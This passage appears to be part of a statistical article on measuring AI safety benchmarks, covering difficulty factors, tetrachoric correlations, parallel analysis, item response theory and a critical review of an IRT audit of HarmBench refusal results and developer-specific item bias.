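In the table, φ is (0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9)/(0.3 × 0.3) = 0.11, and with these pass rates it cannot be higher. The share of models that pass both items is at most the lower pass rate, *p*₁. Substituting *p*₁ for *p*₁₂ gives the ceiling:

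φₘₐₓ = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₂(1 − *p*₁))].

The ceiling is 1 only if the two pass rates are equal. For pass rates of 10% and 50%, it is 0.33.

### Difficulty factors

Suppose the ten models take six items with pass rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and each item separates the stronger models from the weaker ones without error. Items with the same pass rate then have identical results, so they correlate at 1. The other pairs have the highest correlations that their differing pass rates allow.

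| φ | Easy items | Medium items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Medium items | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Hard items | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of the full six-by-six matrix are 3.06, 1.78, 1.16, 0, 0 and 0. The Kaiser rule therefore gives three factors for one skill. In a large enough pool, parallel analysis would also give three, because the eigenvalues of random data approach 1 as the number of AI models grows. An oblique rotation assigns one factor to each pair of items and reproduces every correlation exactly, so the measurement model's fit does not reveal the problem. The ceiling also lowers coefficient alpha, computed here as KR-20, to 0.80, although the scores on these six items contain no error.

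Psychometricians call such artifacts difficulty factors. They are easy to mistake for differences in content when an index takes its easy items from one domain and its hard items from another. If the easy pair was about biology and the hard pair required hacking, an analyst would probably report two distinct abilities.

The problem appeared early in the factor analysis of test items. Ferguson (1941), in *The Factorial Interpretation of Test Difficulty*, explained that the maximum correlation between items shrinks as their difficulties diverge, and that a wider range of difficulties generally produces more factors. The same year, J. P. Guilford reported three factors in a test of pitch discrimination. Bond (1994), in *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?*, finds Ferguson's general statistical explanation of those factors more convincing than Guilford's, which was specific to pitch perception.

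Ferguson suggested using tests of roughly equal difficulty. That would not suit a risk index, which needs hard items to detect new dangers at the frontier and easier ones to separate the weaker models. Wherry and Gaylord (1944), in *Factor Pattern of Test Items and Tests*, instead attributed the problem to the choice of coefficient. They argued that when items share the same content but differ in difficulty, φ reflects only the differences in difficulty, and the analyst needs the tetrachoric correlation to see that the content is the same.

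### Tetrachoric correlations

A tetrachoric correlation estimates how strongly two items would correlate if evaluators could observe a continuous quantity behind each pass or fail. The method assumes that every item *j* has a normally distributed variable *Z*ⱼ and that an AI model passes if its *Z*ⱼ is above a threshold *τ*ⱼ. The pass rate determines the threshold. If *Z*ⱼ has mean 0 and variance 1, a pass rate of 50% puts *τ*ⱼ at 0 and a pass rate of 10% puts it at 1.28. The analyst then finds the correlation *ρ* between the two *Z* variables that best reproduces the two-by-two table of passes and fails on the items.

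When two items both have pass rates of 50%, *ρ* is exactly sin(πφ/2). Suppose that of 120 AI models, 40 pass both items, 40 fail both, 20 pass only the first and 20 pass only the second. Then φ is 0.33 and *ρ* is 0.5.

The next table shows both coefficients for 60 items that reflect a single trait. Twenty items have a pass rate of 90%, twenty of 50% and twenty of 10%, and *ρ* is 0.5 for every pair. The eigenvalues are calculated for an unlimited number of AI models, so they contain no sampling error.

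| Coefficient | First eigenvalue | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 13.9 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Tetrachoric | 30.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Tetrachoric correlations remove the two difficulty factors, but the first component still accounts for only 51% of the variance (30.5/60) because half the variance of each *Z* is specific to its item. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, simulated 100 respondents and 100 items with one ability. The first component explained 49% of the variance when they analyzed passes and fails, and all of it when they analyzed the exact probabilities of passing. A share of about half in real data therefore does not show that the other half comes from further traits.

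Researchers already use tetrachoric correlations to study language models. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) averages each item's tetrachoric correlations with the rest of its benchmark as one way to find items that may be faulty. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) computes the correlations between language models, using their yes-or-no judgments of confidence. Two models can agree perfectly on which questions are hard and still have a low ordinary correlation if one answers yes far more often than the other.

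**Fitting the factors.** Once the analyst has the tetrachoric correlations *r*ⱼₖ, weighted least squares finds the loadings that reproduce them best, giving more weight to the correlations that the data determine more precisely. With one factor, it minimizes

Σ *w*ⱼₖ(*r*ⱼₖ − *λ*ⱼ*λ*ₖ)².

The complete version also accounts for how the errors in different correlations are related, which becomes unmanageable for a benchmark. The 398 HarmBench items that Stewart and colleagues analyzed have 79,003 correlations, so the weight matrix would have more than three billion distinct entries, all estimated from 81 AI models. A common variant, WLSMV, therefore uses only the matrix's diagonal to estimate the loadings and then corrects the test of fit. *Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms on the Assessment of Dimensionality* (Debelak and Tran, 2016) describes an earlier simulation in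 which WLSMV was more accurate than maximum likelihood on Pearson correlations, especially with few response categories.

Tetrachoric factor analysis assumes a normal variable behind each item, and other measurement models can give different factors from the same pass/fail data. *A binary factor model* (2026) compared its own method with tetrachoric factor analysis on a COVID-19 dataset. Its method separated complications of the disease from gender, while the tetrachoric analysis put them in one factor.

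Guessing violates the assumption more directly. If 20% of AI models know the answer to a four-option question and the rest guess, the pass rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. Weak models pass some hard items by luck, which lowers the tetrachoric correlation even if a single trait explains which answers the models know. Carroll (1945), in *The Effect of Difficulty and Chance Success on Correlations between Items*, recommended the tetrachoric coefficient for items of unequal difficulty and proposed correcting the two-by-two table for chance success.

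### Sparse tables

Tetrachoric correlations need many more AI models than most evaluations have, particularly for items that nearly all models pass or fail. For two unrelated items and *n* AI models, the standard error is about 1.57/√*n* if both pass rates are 50% and 2.92/√*n* if both are 10%. With 134 models, these standard errors are 0.14 and 0.25. Two unrelated hard items could therefore easily show a correlation of 0.4.

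Empty cells make the estimate worse. Suppose 100 AI models take an easy item that 90 pass and a hard item that 10 pass, and no model passes only the hard one. The best-fitting *ρ* is then 1. But the cell for passing only the hard item would be empty about a third of the time if the items were unrelated, and more than nine times in ten if *ρ* were 0.5. Analysts often add a small count to empty cells. *Assessing Emotional and Social Intelligence in Portuguese Youth*, for example, adds 0.5 in an analysis of questionnaire items with four response options. Adding 0.5 to the empty cell here while keeping both pass rates fixed lowers the estimate from 1 to about 0.19. Analysts who rely on such correlations should report how they treated empty cells.

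If every model passes an item, or every model fails it, its correlations with other items are undefined and analysts have to leave it out. The number of items lost this way depends on the model pool. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues went from their full set of models to the 134 with complete scores, another 12 items stopped varying. For a risk index, the items that no model passes are often the most important, since they may test abilities that would change a release decision. An evaluator can drop them from the factor analysis and keep them in the index, but then nothing in the analysis supports adding them to the total. An item's correlations are still hard to interpret when only one model passes it. If that is one model in 134, the item can have a φ of at most 0.09 with an item that half of the models pass, and its tetrachoric correlations all depend on that one model.

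Because the analyst estimates each tetrachoric correlation separately, the estimates may also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose item A correlates at 0.9 with both B and C. Then B and C must correlate at 0.62 or more, but the estimate from a small pool may be 0.3. The resulting three-item matrix has eigenvalues of 2.43, 0.70 and −0.13. The negative eigenvalue means that the matrix is not positive definite. Since no component can have a negative variance, the usual shares of explained variance lose their meaning.

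Smoothing algorithms make the calculation possible by replacing the impossible matrix with a nearby possible one, but they don't add the information that a small pool lacks. A simple method raises the negative eigenvalue to zero and rescales the matrix, which here changes the correlations from 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.81, 0.81 and 0.32. Debelak and Tran compared three algorithms in simulations and recommended one based on minimum trace factor analysis, which generally changes only a few correlations.

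Safety benchmarks usually have far more items than there are AI models that have taken them. With 81 models and 398 items, at least 318 eigenvalues of the φ matrix are exactly 0, whatever the items measure. Takayama and Shimizu's results suggest how much this can matter for the virology questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark. The first eigenvalue was 2.2 times the second in pass/fail results from 79 language models, and 8.2 times the second in answer probabilities from about 6,480 models. The pools of models and the testing procedures also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either sample size or scoring.

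### Random data with no trait, or with one

The result of parallel analysis depends on the random data the analyst chooses. For pass/fail items, the simplest choice is to generate each column independently with the same pass rate as the real item, or to shuffle the real column. Stewart and colleagues matched pass rates in this way in their eigenvalue check of HarmBench. No common trait links the items in such data, so an eigenvalue above the random ones is evidence against the hypothesis that the real items have nothing in common. For a risk index, it is usually more useful to test whether one trait is enough to explain the correlations.

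In the 60-item example, the second eigenvalue of the φ matrix is 3.7 even before sampling error. Sixty unrelated columns for 134 AI models typically have a largest eigenvalue of about 2.7, so parallel analysis would retain a second factor, although one trait generated all the data. Giving the unrelated columns the same pass rates as the items does not help, because difficulty factors appear only when items of different difficulty also share a trait.

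To test whether one trait is enough, the analyst fits a one-trait measurement model to the real results, simulates many datasets from it with the same numbers of AI models and items, and records the second eigenvalue of each dataset. If the real data's second eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the simulated ones, one trait is probably too few. Difficulty factors appear in both the real and the simulated data, so they no longer count as evidence for a second trait. Green, Thompson and colleagues (2014) study a general version, revised parallel analysis, in *Type I and Type II Error Rates and Overall Accuracy*. It tests the *k*th factor against data simulated with *k* − 1 factors.

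This test's accuracy depends on the one-trait model that generates the comparison data. *Revised Parallel Analysis with non-normal ability and a guessing parameter* (2019) found that mild skew in the distribution of ability had little effect. But when the real items allowed guessing and the fitted model did not, the test rejected a single trait far too often. Multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge also allow guessing, and a lenient judge could have a similar effect by passing some responses regardless of the AI model's ability.

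The random data also have to go through the same steps as the real data. Tetrachoric correlations have larger sampling errors than ordinary ones, so comparing their eigenvalues with those of continuous random data tends to produce too many factors. *Searching for G* reanalyzed a reasoning test that had appeared to have five factors under such a comparison, and found two when the random eigenvalues came from resampled test data. However, the largest eigenvalue of the real data also fell from 5.92 to 3.43 between the two analyses, so something besides the random data must have changed.

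Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a parallel analysis by shuffling the 5,055 items that still varied among their 134 models. It retained 22 components, while their other criteria retained two or three. They treat 22 as an upper bound and note that the method retains too many components when there are far fewer models than items. Difficulty factors may well account for some of the 22, because the shuffled data only show what to expect if the items share no trait at all.

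### What simulations say about sample size

*A systematic approach to identify and evaluate missing data patterns and mechanisms* (2020) gives the most direct figures on sample size. Its binary variables record whether a survey answer is missing, but the statistical problem is the same as with pass/fail scores. For each sample size, the paper tested parallel analysis with Pearson correlations under 36 conditions and counted the conditions in which the method found the right number of components at least 95% of the time.

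| Sample size | Conditions with at least 95% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36 of 36 |
| 250 | 31 of 36 |
| 100 | 14 of 36 |

With 100 cases and a rate of 10%, only 2 of 12 conditions reached that standard. The two large safety studies used 81 and 134 AI models, which is close to the sample size in the bottom row.

Simulation results conflict on which correlation to use. Cosemans and colleagues conclude that Pearson correlations are better than tetrachoric ones for choosing the number of factors in binary data, which they note contradicts the usual advice. They mention a single cutoff for turning the simulation's continuous values into 0s and 1s. If they applied that cutoff to every item in a dataset, the items would have had similar pass rates, and difficulty factors would have been unlikely to arise. Their result would then not apply to a benchmark whose pass rates run from 5% to 95%.

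*Three approaches to determining the dimensionality of binary items* also provides evidence against tetrachoric correlations. It varied the spread of item difficulties and found that eigenvalues were mostly unsatisfactory with any coefficient, but that covariances gave better results than tetrachoric correlations. Covariances reduce the influence of very easy and very hard items, which have little variance. In the six-item example, the second component's share of the variance is 30% with φ and 19% with covariances.

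The evidence is also mixed for items that measure a single trait. *Performance of Parallel Analysis in Retrieving Unidimensionality* argues that parallel analysis is unsuitable for such items when they are binary, because sample size, item discrimination and the type of correlation all affect the result considerably. *Assessing Dimensionality of IRT Models Using Traditional and Revised Parallel Analyses* found that the traditional method with tetrachoric correlations and principal components did best when there was only one trait. With about a hundred AI models, an evaluator probably should not rely on any one of these procedures alone. An evaluator can be more confident in a second factor if it appears with both correlation coefficients, is stronger than simulated one-trait data would produce, and has items that differ in content and not just in pass rate.

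### Turning graded results into pass/fail

Many AI evaluations produce graded results, such as a five-point rating, the number of steps completed in a simulated attack, or a success rate over repeated runs. Evaluators then choose a threshold and keep only whether each AI model passed. If the score is normally distributed, a threshold at the median lowers its correlation with any other normally distributed variable by 20%, and a threshold that only 10% of AI models pass lowers it by 41%. For detecting a weak correlation, the median threshold loses about as much information as dropping 36% of the AI models, and the 10% threshold loses about as much as dropping two thirds.

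Takayama and Shimizu measured a similar loss for 22 language models that appeared in two sets of MMLU results. The typical standard error of a model's estimated ability was 0.50 with pass/fail results and 0.13 with the probability assigned to the correct answer. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of items, the pass/fail test would need about 16 times as many items to be as precise. Differences in the testing procedures may explain part of the gap. Answer probabilities are also unavailable for many models, and for a model that reasons before it answers, the probability of the next word is not the probability of a correct final answer.

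The choice of threshold can also create factors. Suppose six simulated attacks have ten steps each, and the AI models rank in the same order on every attack by number of steps completed. If the evaluator sets each threshold so that half of the models pass, every φ is 1 and there is a single factor. If the evaluator instead requires only the first step in two attacks, the first five steps in two others and all ten in the last two, the pass rates might be 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The three difficulty factors then reappear, even though the models' behavior is the same.

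Repeated runs raise the same problem, but the solution is simpler. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts has a 65% chance of passing if one success in ten runs is enough, and practically no chance if all ten have to succeed. The first rule makes sense for an attack that a malicious user can easily retry, and the second for one that has to work the first time. An analyst studying the structure of the test needs neither rule, because Takayama and Shimizu's measurement model accepts the number of successes directly and needs no more parameters per item than it would for a single pass or fail. Extra runs make each result more precise, but the number of AI models still limits how well the analyst can estimate the properties of the items.

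A model usually has to finish one step of an attack before it can start the next, so the steps are not repeated attempts at the same thing. Scoring them requires a graded measurement model, which estimates a separate threshold for each level of the score. Stewart and colleagues decided against one for HarmBench because each additional threshold would depend on the same small pool of models. The average of two five-point ratings can take nine values, so a full graded model would need eight thresholds and a discrimination parameter for each item. That makes 3,582 item parameters, compared with 796 for pass/fail scoring. A rating that only two of 81 models received gives very little information about where its threshold lies.

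That was a reasonable decision for their purpose, and they acknowledge that their strict cutoff discards gradations that another cutoff might reveal. Merging the nine values into three would have been a compromise, requiring 1,194 item parameters. If the ratings already exist, an evaluator can also repeat the analysis at two or three cutoffs with almost no extra work, and distrust any factor that appears at only one.

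Graded scoring is most useful when the intermediate levels matter for the decision and enough AI models reach them. In an attack with ten steps, pass/fail scoring gives 0 both to a model that completes nine and to one that never starts. A developer deciding whether its next model needs stronger safeguards would want to know which of these describes its current model.

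## Item response theory

Correlations between pass/fail items depend on both how hard the items are and how closely they are related. Item response theory (IRT) separates the two by modeling the probability that a given AI model passes a given item. It estimates each AI model's position *θ* on a latent variable and each item's parameters on the same scale. Examination programs such as PISA, the international survey of school pupils, have long used the method, and *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) reviews the statistics behind it.

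### From the Rasch model to several dimensions

The Rasch model is the simplest version. It gives each item one parameter, its difficulty *b*:

P(pass) = *σ*(*θ* − *b*), where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

An AI model whose *θ* equals the item's difficulty, *b*, passes half the time. A model one unit above *b* passes 73% of the time, and a model two units above passes 88% of the time. The units are called logits because *θ* − *b* is the natural logarithm of the odds of passing, P/(1 − P).

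The gap between two AI models is then the same number of logits on every item. Suppose model X passes one item in 73% of runs and model Y in 50%, and they pass a harder item in 27% and 12% of runs. The gaps are 23 and 15 percentage points, but both equal one logit.

Under the Rasch model, the total score also contains all the information about *θ* in the results. If an AI model passed 12 of 20 items, knowing which 12 does not change the estimate of *θ*. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, proves the converse. If the chance of passing depends only on *θ* − *b*, and the plain total is enough to estimate *θ*, the curve has to be the Rasch curve. The chapter concludes that anyone who reports only an average score should first test whether the Rasch model fits. That follows for a reflective index but not for a formative one, which isn't meant to measure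 a *θ*.

The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) adds a discrimination *a*, which sets how steeply the chance of passing rises around the difficulty:

P(pass) = *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*)).

In the two-parameter logistic model, the estimate of *θ* depends on which items an AI model passed, because it is based on the sum of those items' discriminations. Suppose four items have difficulty 0 and discriminations of 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. One AI model passes only the first two and another passes only the last two. Both pass two items, but their discriminations sum to 3.5 for the first AI model and 1 for the second. The best estimates of *θ* are 0.88 and −0.88, so a cut score of 0 would separate the two AI models.

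Those weights reflect how closely each item follows the latent variable, not how much harm a pass implies, so an item that tests a catastrophic skill would get a low weight if few other items relate to that skill.

The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor *c* for successes that don't depend on ability:

P(pass) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*)).

On a multiple-choice question with four options, *c* would be about 0.25. A lenient judge can create a floor as well.

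For several latent variables, the multidimensional 2PL puts a weighted sum inside the curve:

P(pass) = *σ*(*d* + *a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + …).

The intercept *d* replaces the difficulty, and a higher *d* means an easier item. In this model, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. If a hacking task depends equally on coding and persistence, with *a*₁ = *a*₂ = 1 and *d* = −2, an AI model with abilities of 3 and −1 has a 50% chance of success, the same as one with abilities of 1 and 1. This may be wrong for an attack that needs both abilities. Chen and colleagues describe alternatives in which an examinee needs every relevant skill to pass, apart from lucky guesses and slips.

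As in factor analysis, an analyst can rotate the dimensions of this model without changing its predictions, unless a confirmatory version fixes which items belong to which dimension. If the model uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one and its latent variables are normally distributed, it makes the same assumptions as tetrachoric factor analysis. If *θ* has a standard deviation of 1, a logistic discrimination of 1.5 corresponds to a factor loading of about 0.66.

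All these models assume local independence, which means that items are unrelated once *θ* is held fixed. They can also place AI models that took different sets of items on one scale, if the sets overlap enough. So an evaluator could in principle replace half of an index's items and still compare new scores with old ones, if the retained items keep their parameters.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted one- to four-parameter models to each of their eight safety benchmarks. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discriminations on all eight. AIC, which adds a penalty of 2 per parameter to the measure of misfit, was also lower with unequal discriminations, but BIC, which has a heavier penalty, was lower for the equal-discrimination Rasch model on seven. The researchers attribute the BIC result to its penalty and point out that the fitted discriminations vary about tenfold within every benchmark.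 But fitted discriminations also vary by chance when they are estimated from only about 170 AI models, so the spread is weaker evidence than it looks. The three-parameter model improved AIC only on HarmBench, plausibly because of lenient judging.

AI models also allow a test that isn't possible with people, because they can answer the same question many times without remembering it. As Stanford AIMS Lab explains, repeated runs give a direct estimate of each model's chance of passing each item, and an analyst can then check whether the gaps between models are consistent across items. If the gaps vary but the order of the models doesn't, the ranking still holds, but a given difference in *θ* no longer means the same thing on every item. If the order changes between items by more than chance would explain, a single *θ* cannot rank the models. Passing the test wouldn't establish validity, since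 a benchmark whose answers leaked into the training data could show perfectly regular gaps that reflect memorization.

### Information at the cut score

Classical test theory gives one standard error for the whole scale. In IRT the standard error depends on where an AI model stands relative to the items. For a result *x*, which is 1 or 0, the log-likelihood of *θ* is

*ℓ*(*θ*) = *x* ln P + (1 − *x*) ln(1 − P).

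In the 2PL, P rises with *θ* at the rate *a*P(1 − P). The slope of *ℓ* is therefore *a*(*x* − P), and the slope of that slope is −*a*²P(1 − P). The more sharply the likelihood curves around its peak, the more precisely the result locates *θ*. The curvature with its sign reversed is the item's information:

*I*(*θ*) = *a*²P(1 − P).

Under local independence the information of different items adds up, and the standard error of *θ* is about 1/√(total information).

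Suppose 20 items with a discrimination of 1.5 all have their difficulty exactly at the cut score. An AI model at the cut score passes each with probability 0.5, so each item contributes 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.5625 to the test information. The total is 11.25, and the standard error is 1/√11.25 = 0.30. If the items' difficulty is instead two logits below the cut score, the model passes each with probability *σ*(3) = 0.953, and the information per item drops to 2.25 × 0.953 × 0.047 = 0.10.

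| Twenty items with *a* = 1.5 | Chance of passing at the cut score | Total information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty at the cut score | 0.50 | 11.25 | 0.30 |
| Same, with a guessing floor of 0.25 | 0.63 | 6.75 | 0.38 |
| Two logits too easy | 0.95 | 2.03 | 0.70 |

A 95% interval around a model at the cut score extends 0.58 logits either way with the well-placed items and 1.37 with the easy ones. About 111 of the easy items would be needed to match the precision of 20 well-placed ones. This is also why a saturated benchmark is of little use in decisions about a frontier model, even if it has many prompts.

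An evaluator can use the formula to build a short test. For a release decision, the best items are those with the most information at the cut score, regardless of where the average AI model falls on the scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues aimed instead to reproduce full benchmark scores from fewer items. In adaptive testing, a program picks the most informative item at the current estimate of *θ*, scores the response, updates the estimate and repeats. With about ten items, this method estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than random selection. By 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. One likely reason is that a full benchmark score counts every item equally, including items that add almost no information about *θ*.

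### Small pools, runaway discriminations and priors

The standard errors above treat *a* and *b* as known. In practice the analyst estimates them from the same small pool of AI models, and some discrimination parameters then have no finite estimate.

Suppose six AI models have known abilities of −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the upper three pass an item of difficulty 0 while the lower three fail it. The likelihood of this result is 0.14 if *a* is 1, 0.59 if *a* is 3 and 0.99 if *a* is 10. It keeps rising toward 1 as *a* increases, so maximum likelihood would make the curve a vertical step. Such perfect splits are common in small pools of models and become rare as the pool grows. Difficulty estimates can also diverge when nearly every model passes an item or nearly every model fails it.

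A prior prevents this by making extreme values implausible before the data come in. If ln *a* has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the most probable discrimination in the example is about 1.1. With sixty AI models, ten at each of the six positions and still a perfect split, it would be about 4, because the prior has less influence when there is more evidence.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a log-normal prior on discriminations and a normal prior on intercepts. To check the priors' effect, they split the AI models into random halves, fitted each half separately, and compared the 25 items with the highest discriminations in the first half with the same items in the second. On HarmBench, these items kept 38% of their fitted discrimination without priors and 76% with them. On AdvBench, they kept 28% without priors and 68% with them.

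Most of the loss in discrimination comes from selecting the items with the highest estimates. Those estimates are high partly because the items discriminate well and partly by chance, and the chance part doesn't carry over to other AI models. The loss directly reduces precision, since an item's information at its difficulty is *a*²/4. If 20 items with difficulties at the cut score seemed to have discriminations of 1.5 but really had 76% of that, the standard error there would be 0.39 instead of 0.30. At 38%, it would be 0.78.

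Retention alone does not show that a prior is good. An extremely strong prior would give every item the same discrimination in both halves, and retention would be 100%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the estimates unchanged, which makes this less of a concern. A better test of the prior would be to predict the results of AI models left out of the fit.

Priors on *θ* need more care in a risk index. If an AI model passes every item, maximum likelihood puts its *θ* at infinity. The usual remedy, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also adopt, is to assume that *θ* follows a standard normal distribution and take the most probable value. For a model that passes all 20 well-placed items from the example, with the cut score at 0, this gives about 1.8, whether its true *θ* is 2 or 5. The prior pulls the most unusual model toward the average, but the developer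 most needs to recognize that model in an index of dangerous skills. A developer whose model passes every item needs harder items, and should read the estimate as a lower limit until it has them.

### The HarmBench audit

Stewart and colleagues used IRT to test whether a single attribute, which they call "harmful refusal", could explain the HarmBench results in HELM Safety. An AI model passes an item by refusing the request, so a higher *θ* means a safer model. Because the other three relevant datasets were saturated, they analyzed 81 AI models on the 398 HarmBench items on which results still varied: 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests for copyrighted text.

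Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of the responses, fitted each measurement model to the rest and predicted the hidden ones, then repeated this with four other random divisions. For each fit, they tried twenty starting points and kept the one that did best on the visible responses. Their main criterion is log-loss, the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual result). Lower is better, and guessing 50% every time gives 0.693. The last column below shows deviance, the misfit on the visible responses, calculated by subtracting the parameter penalty from their reported AIC values.

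| Measurement model | Latent variables | Log-loss, hidden responses | Deviance, visible responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 | 24,052 |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 | 16,200 |
| 3PL | 1 | 0.322 | 15,050 |
| 2PL, exploratory | 2 | 0.287 | 12,604 |
| 2PL, exploratory | 3 | 0.284 | 12,520 |
| 2PL, exploratory | 10 | 0.284 | 12,760 |
| Rasch, named factors | 3 | 0.263 | 12,599 |
| 2PL, named factors | 3 | 0.258 | 11,629 |
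| 2PL, named factors | 7 | 0.255 | 11,235 |

The first row does not show how well a one-dimensional model can fit the data. A Rasch model is a 2PL with equal discriminations, so the best-fitting 2PL can never fit the visible responses worse than the Rasch model does, yet the fitted 2PL's deviance here is 50% higher. Overfitting would have the opposite effect, improving the fit to the visible responses and worsening the fit to the hidden ones. The estimation used an approximate method, variational inference, and probably ended far from the best values. The drop from 0.470 to 0.287 when a second dimension is added therefore comes mostly from correcting a failed fit, and it should not be cited as evidence about HarmBench.

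Stewart and colleagues' main comparison is between the three named factors and the 3PL, the best one-dimensional model in their main table. The named factors reduce log-loss from 0.322 to 0.258, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual results rises from 72% to 77%. They did better in all five divisions and from every starting point. The two Rasch models, which have far fewer parameters to get wrong, show about the same gap, 0.330 against 0.263. This is probably the most trustworthy comparison in the study, and it is evidence against a single dimension.

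The exploratory fits have a milder form of the same problem. Every added dimension should reduce the deviance, but it stays between about 12,500 and 12,800 from two dimensions to ten. The exploratory three-dimensional model also fits the visible responses worse than the named one, even though it includes the named model as a special case. So the plateau in the exploratory models' predictive performance doesn't show that two dimensions are enough, and the named factors' advantage over the exploratory ones is weak evidence that the names are right.

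The factors for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, but copyright correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues give a convincing reason: reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the AI model memorized it in training, and much less on whether the model recognizes and declines a harmful request.

Stewart and colleagues then removed the copyright items and compared a one-dimensional 2PL with a version that separates direct from contextual requests. Log-loss was 0.293 with one dimension and 0.278 with two, and the two-dimensional version did better in all five new divisions of the data. The improvement is small, raising the typical probability given to the observed response from 74.6% to about 75.7%. They don't report a comparison of Rasch models on this subset, which would have been reassuring because the one-dimensional 2PL had failed on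 the full set. They say the result does not establish two distinct constructs. The copyright items thus account for most of the demonstrated departure from one dimension. They make up a quarter of the benchmark, and an index of danger could leave them out.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, a page in its collection of benchmark data, reports a separate analysis of the same 81 AI models. It fitted a one-dimensional Rasch model to all 400 items, with a fifth of the responses held out. The AUC on the held-out responses was 0.924, meaning that a randomly chosen pass had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen fail 92% of the time. One dimension therefore orders the results well, although the AUC can't show whether adding a second would do better.

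The audit's holdout method limits what a developer can take from it. Stewart and colleagues hid individual responses rather than whole AI models, so when they predicted a hidden response, they had already seen about 318 others from the same model. This tests how well a measurement model predicts missing responses from AI models already in the data, whereas a release decision concerns an AI model that isn't in the data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did hold out whole AI models, and adding a second dimension still improved their predictions, but their eight benchmarks differ from one another much more than HarmBench's three kinds of request do.

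The other is the preliminary check with random matrices, in which several eigenvalues exceeded those of unrelated pass/fail columns. Stewart and colleagues mention an "item-correlation matrix" but don't say which correlation they computed. They expect one factor plus noise to produce a single large eigenvalue, but with ordinary φ correlations a single trait can produce several, because differences in item difficulty create additional factors. Unless the coefficients were tetrachoric, this check adds little to the case for more than one trait.

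The findings also apply only to HELM's version of the benchmark. HELM sends each request directly, while the original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to its requests and uses its own classifier to judge the responses. A model's refusals under attack could have a different structure.

### Items that favor one developer's models

If one attribute explains all the results, two AI models with the same *θ* should have the same chance of passing any item, whoever built them. An item that violates this shows differential item functioning (DIF). In the 2PL, Chen and colleagues express it with an extra term for group membership:

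ln(P/(1 − P)) = *aθ* + *d* + *γG*.

*G* is 1 for models from one group and 0 for the others, and *γ* is the first group's advantage at equal *θ*. With *γ* = 1, a model that would otherwise pass half the time passes 73% of the time. Groups can differ in average score without DIF. In the audit, models available only through a company's interface passed 77.6% of HarmBench items and open-weight models passed 50.7%, but no item showed significant DIF between them under the strict criterion described below.

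The main method was the Mantel–Haenszel test, which sorts AI models into bands of similar *θ* and compares groups within each band. The next table uses invented data with the audit's group sizes, 21 models from one developer and 11 from another.

| Band of *θ* | X passes | X fails | Y passes | Y fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| High | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

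For each band, the analyst multiplies X's passes by Y's fails and divides by the number of models in the band. These values sum to 0.47 over the three bands. The same calculation with X's fails and Y's passes gives 2.82. The ratio of the first sum to the second is 0.17, so at equal *θ* the odds that a model from X passes are about a sixth of the odds for one from Y. The groups are so small that one response can roughly halve this ratio. It would be 0.08, or about a twelfth, if the single Y model that failed in the lowest band had passed.

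Testing 398 items at the 5% level would flag about 20 by chance. Stewart and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 tables without DIF and recorded the largest statistic in each. Under the strict criterion, they flagged an item only if its statistic exceeded 95% of those maxima. They also ran a logistic regression that treats *θ* as continuous instead of dividing it into bands.

| Models matched on | Items | Flags at the 5% level per item | Strict flags | Strict flags, logistic |
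|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score for all items | 398 | 94 | 13 | 17 |
| Score for direct requests | 199 | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Score for contextual requests | 99 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Score for copyright requests | 100 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Thirteen items showed differential item functioning (DIF) between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models when the models were matched on a single score, but only one did when they were matched on three separate scores. This suggests that the models differ in which kinds of requests they refuse. Two models with equal totals may have reached them differently, one by refusing copyright requests and the other by refusing contextual ones. Items then appear to favor one developer until the analyst matches the models on each score separately.

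Stewart and colleagues rightly decline to conclude that developers make no difference, because DIF analysis can only find items that depart from the rest of their scale. Suppose one company trained its models to refuse every kind of copyright request more often. If the analyst matches models on a score made up of those copyright items, the training has already raised that score, and no single item stands out. Since *aθ* + *d* + *γ* = *a*(*θ* + *γ*/*a*) + *d*, an advantage on every item is indistinguishable from a higher *θ* if all items have the same *a* and *γ*.

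The looser counts also suggest that more items are still flagged than chance would explain. The three separate scores leave a total of 50 items flagged at the 5% level, where chance would produce about 20. Cybercrime items were still flagged when Stewart and colleagues used seven scores, one per type of harm, with 2 strict flags in the main test and 4 in the regression. Part of the excess may arise because models from the same developer are closely related, which the simulations did not include.

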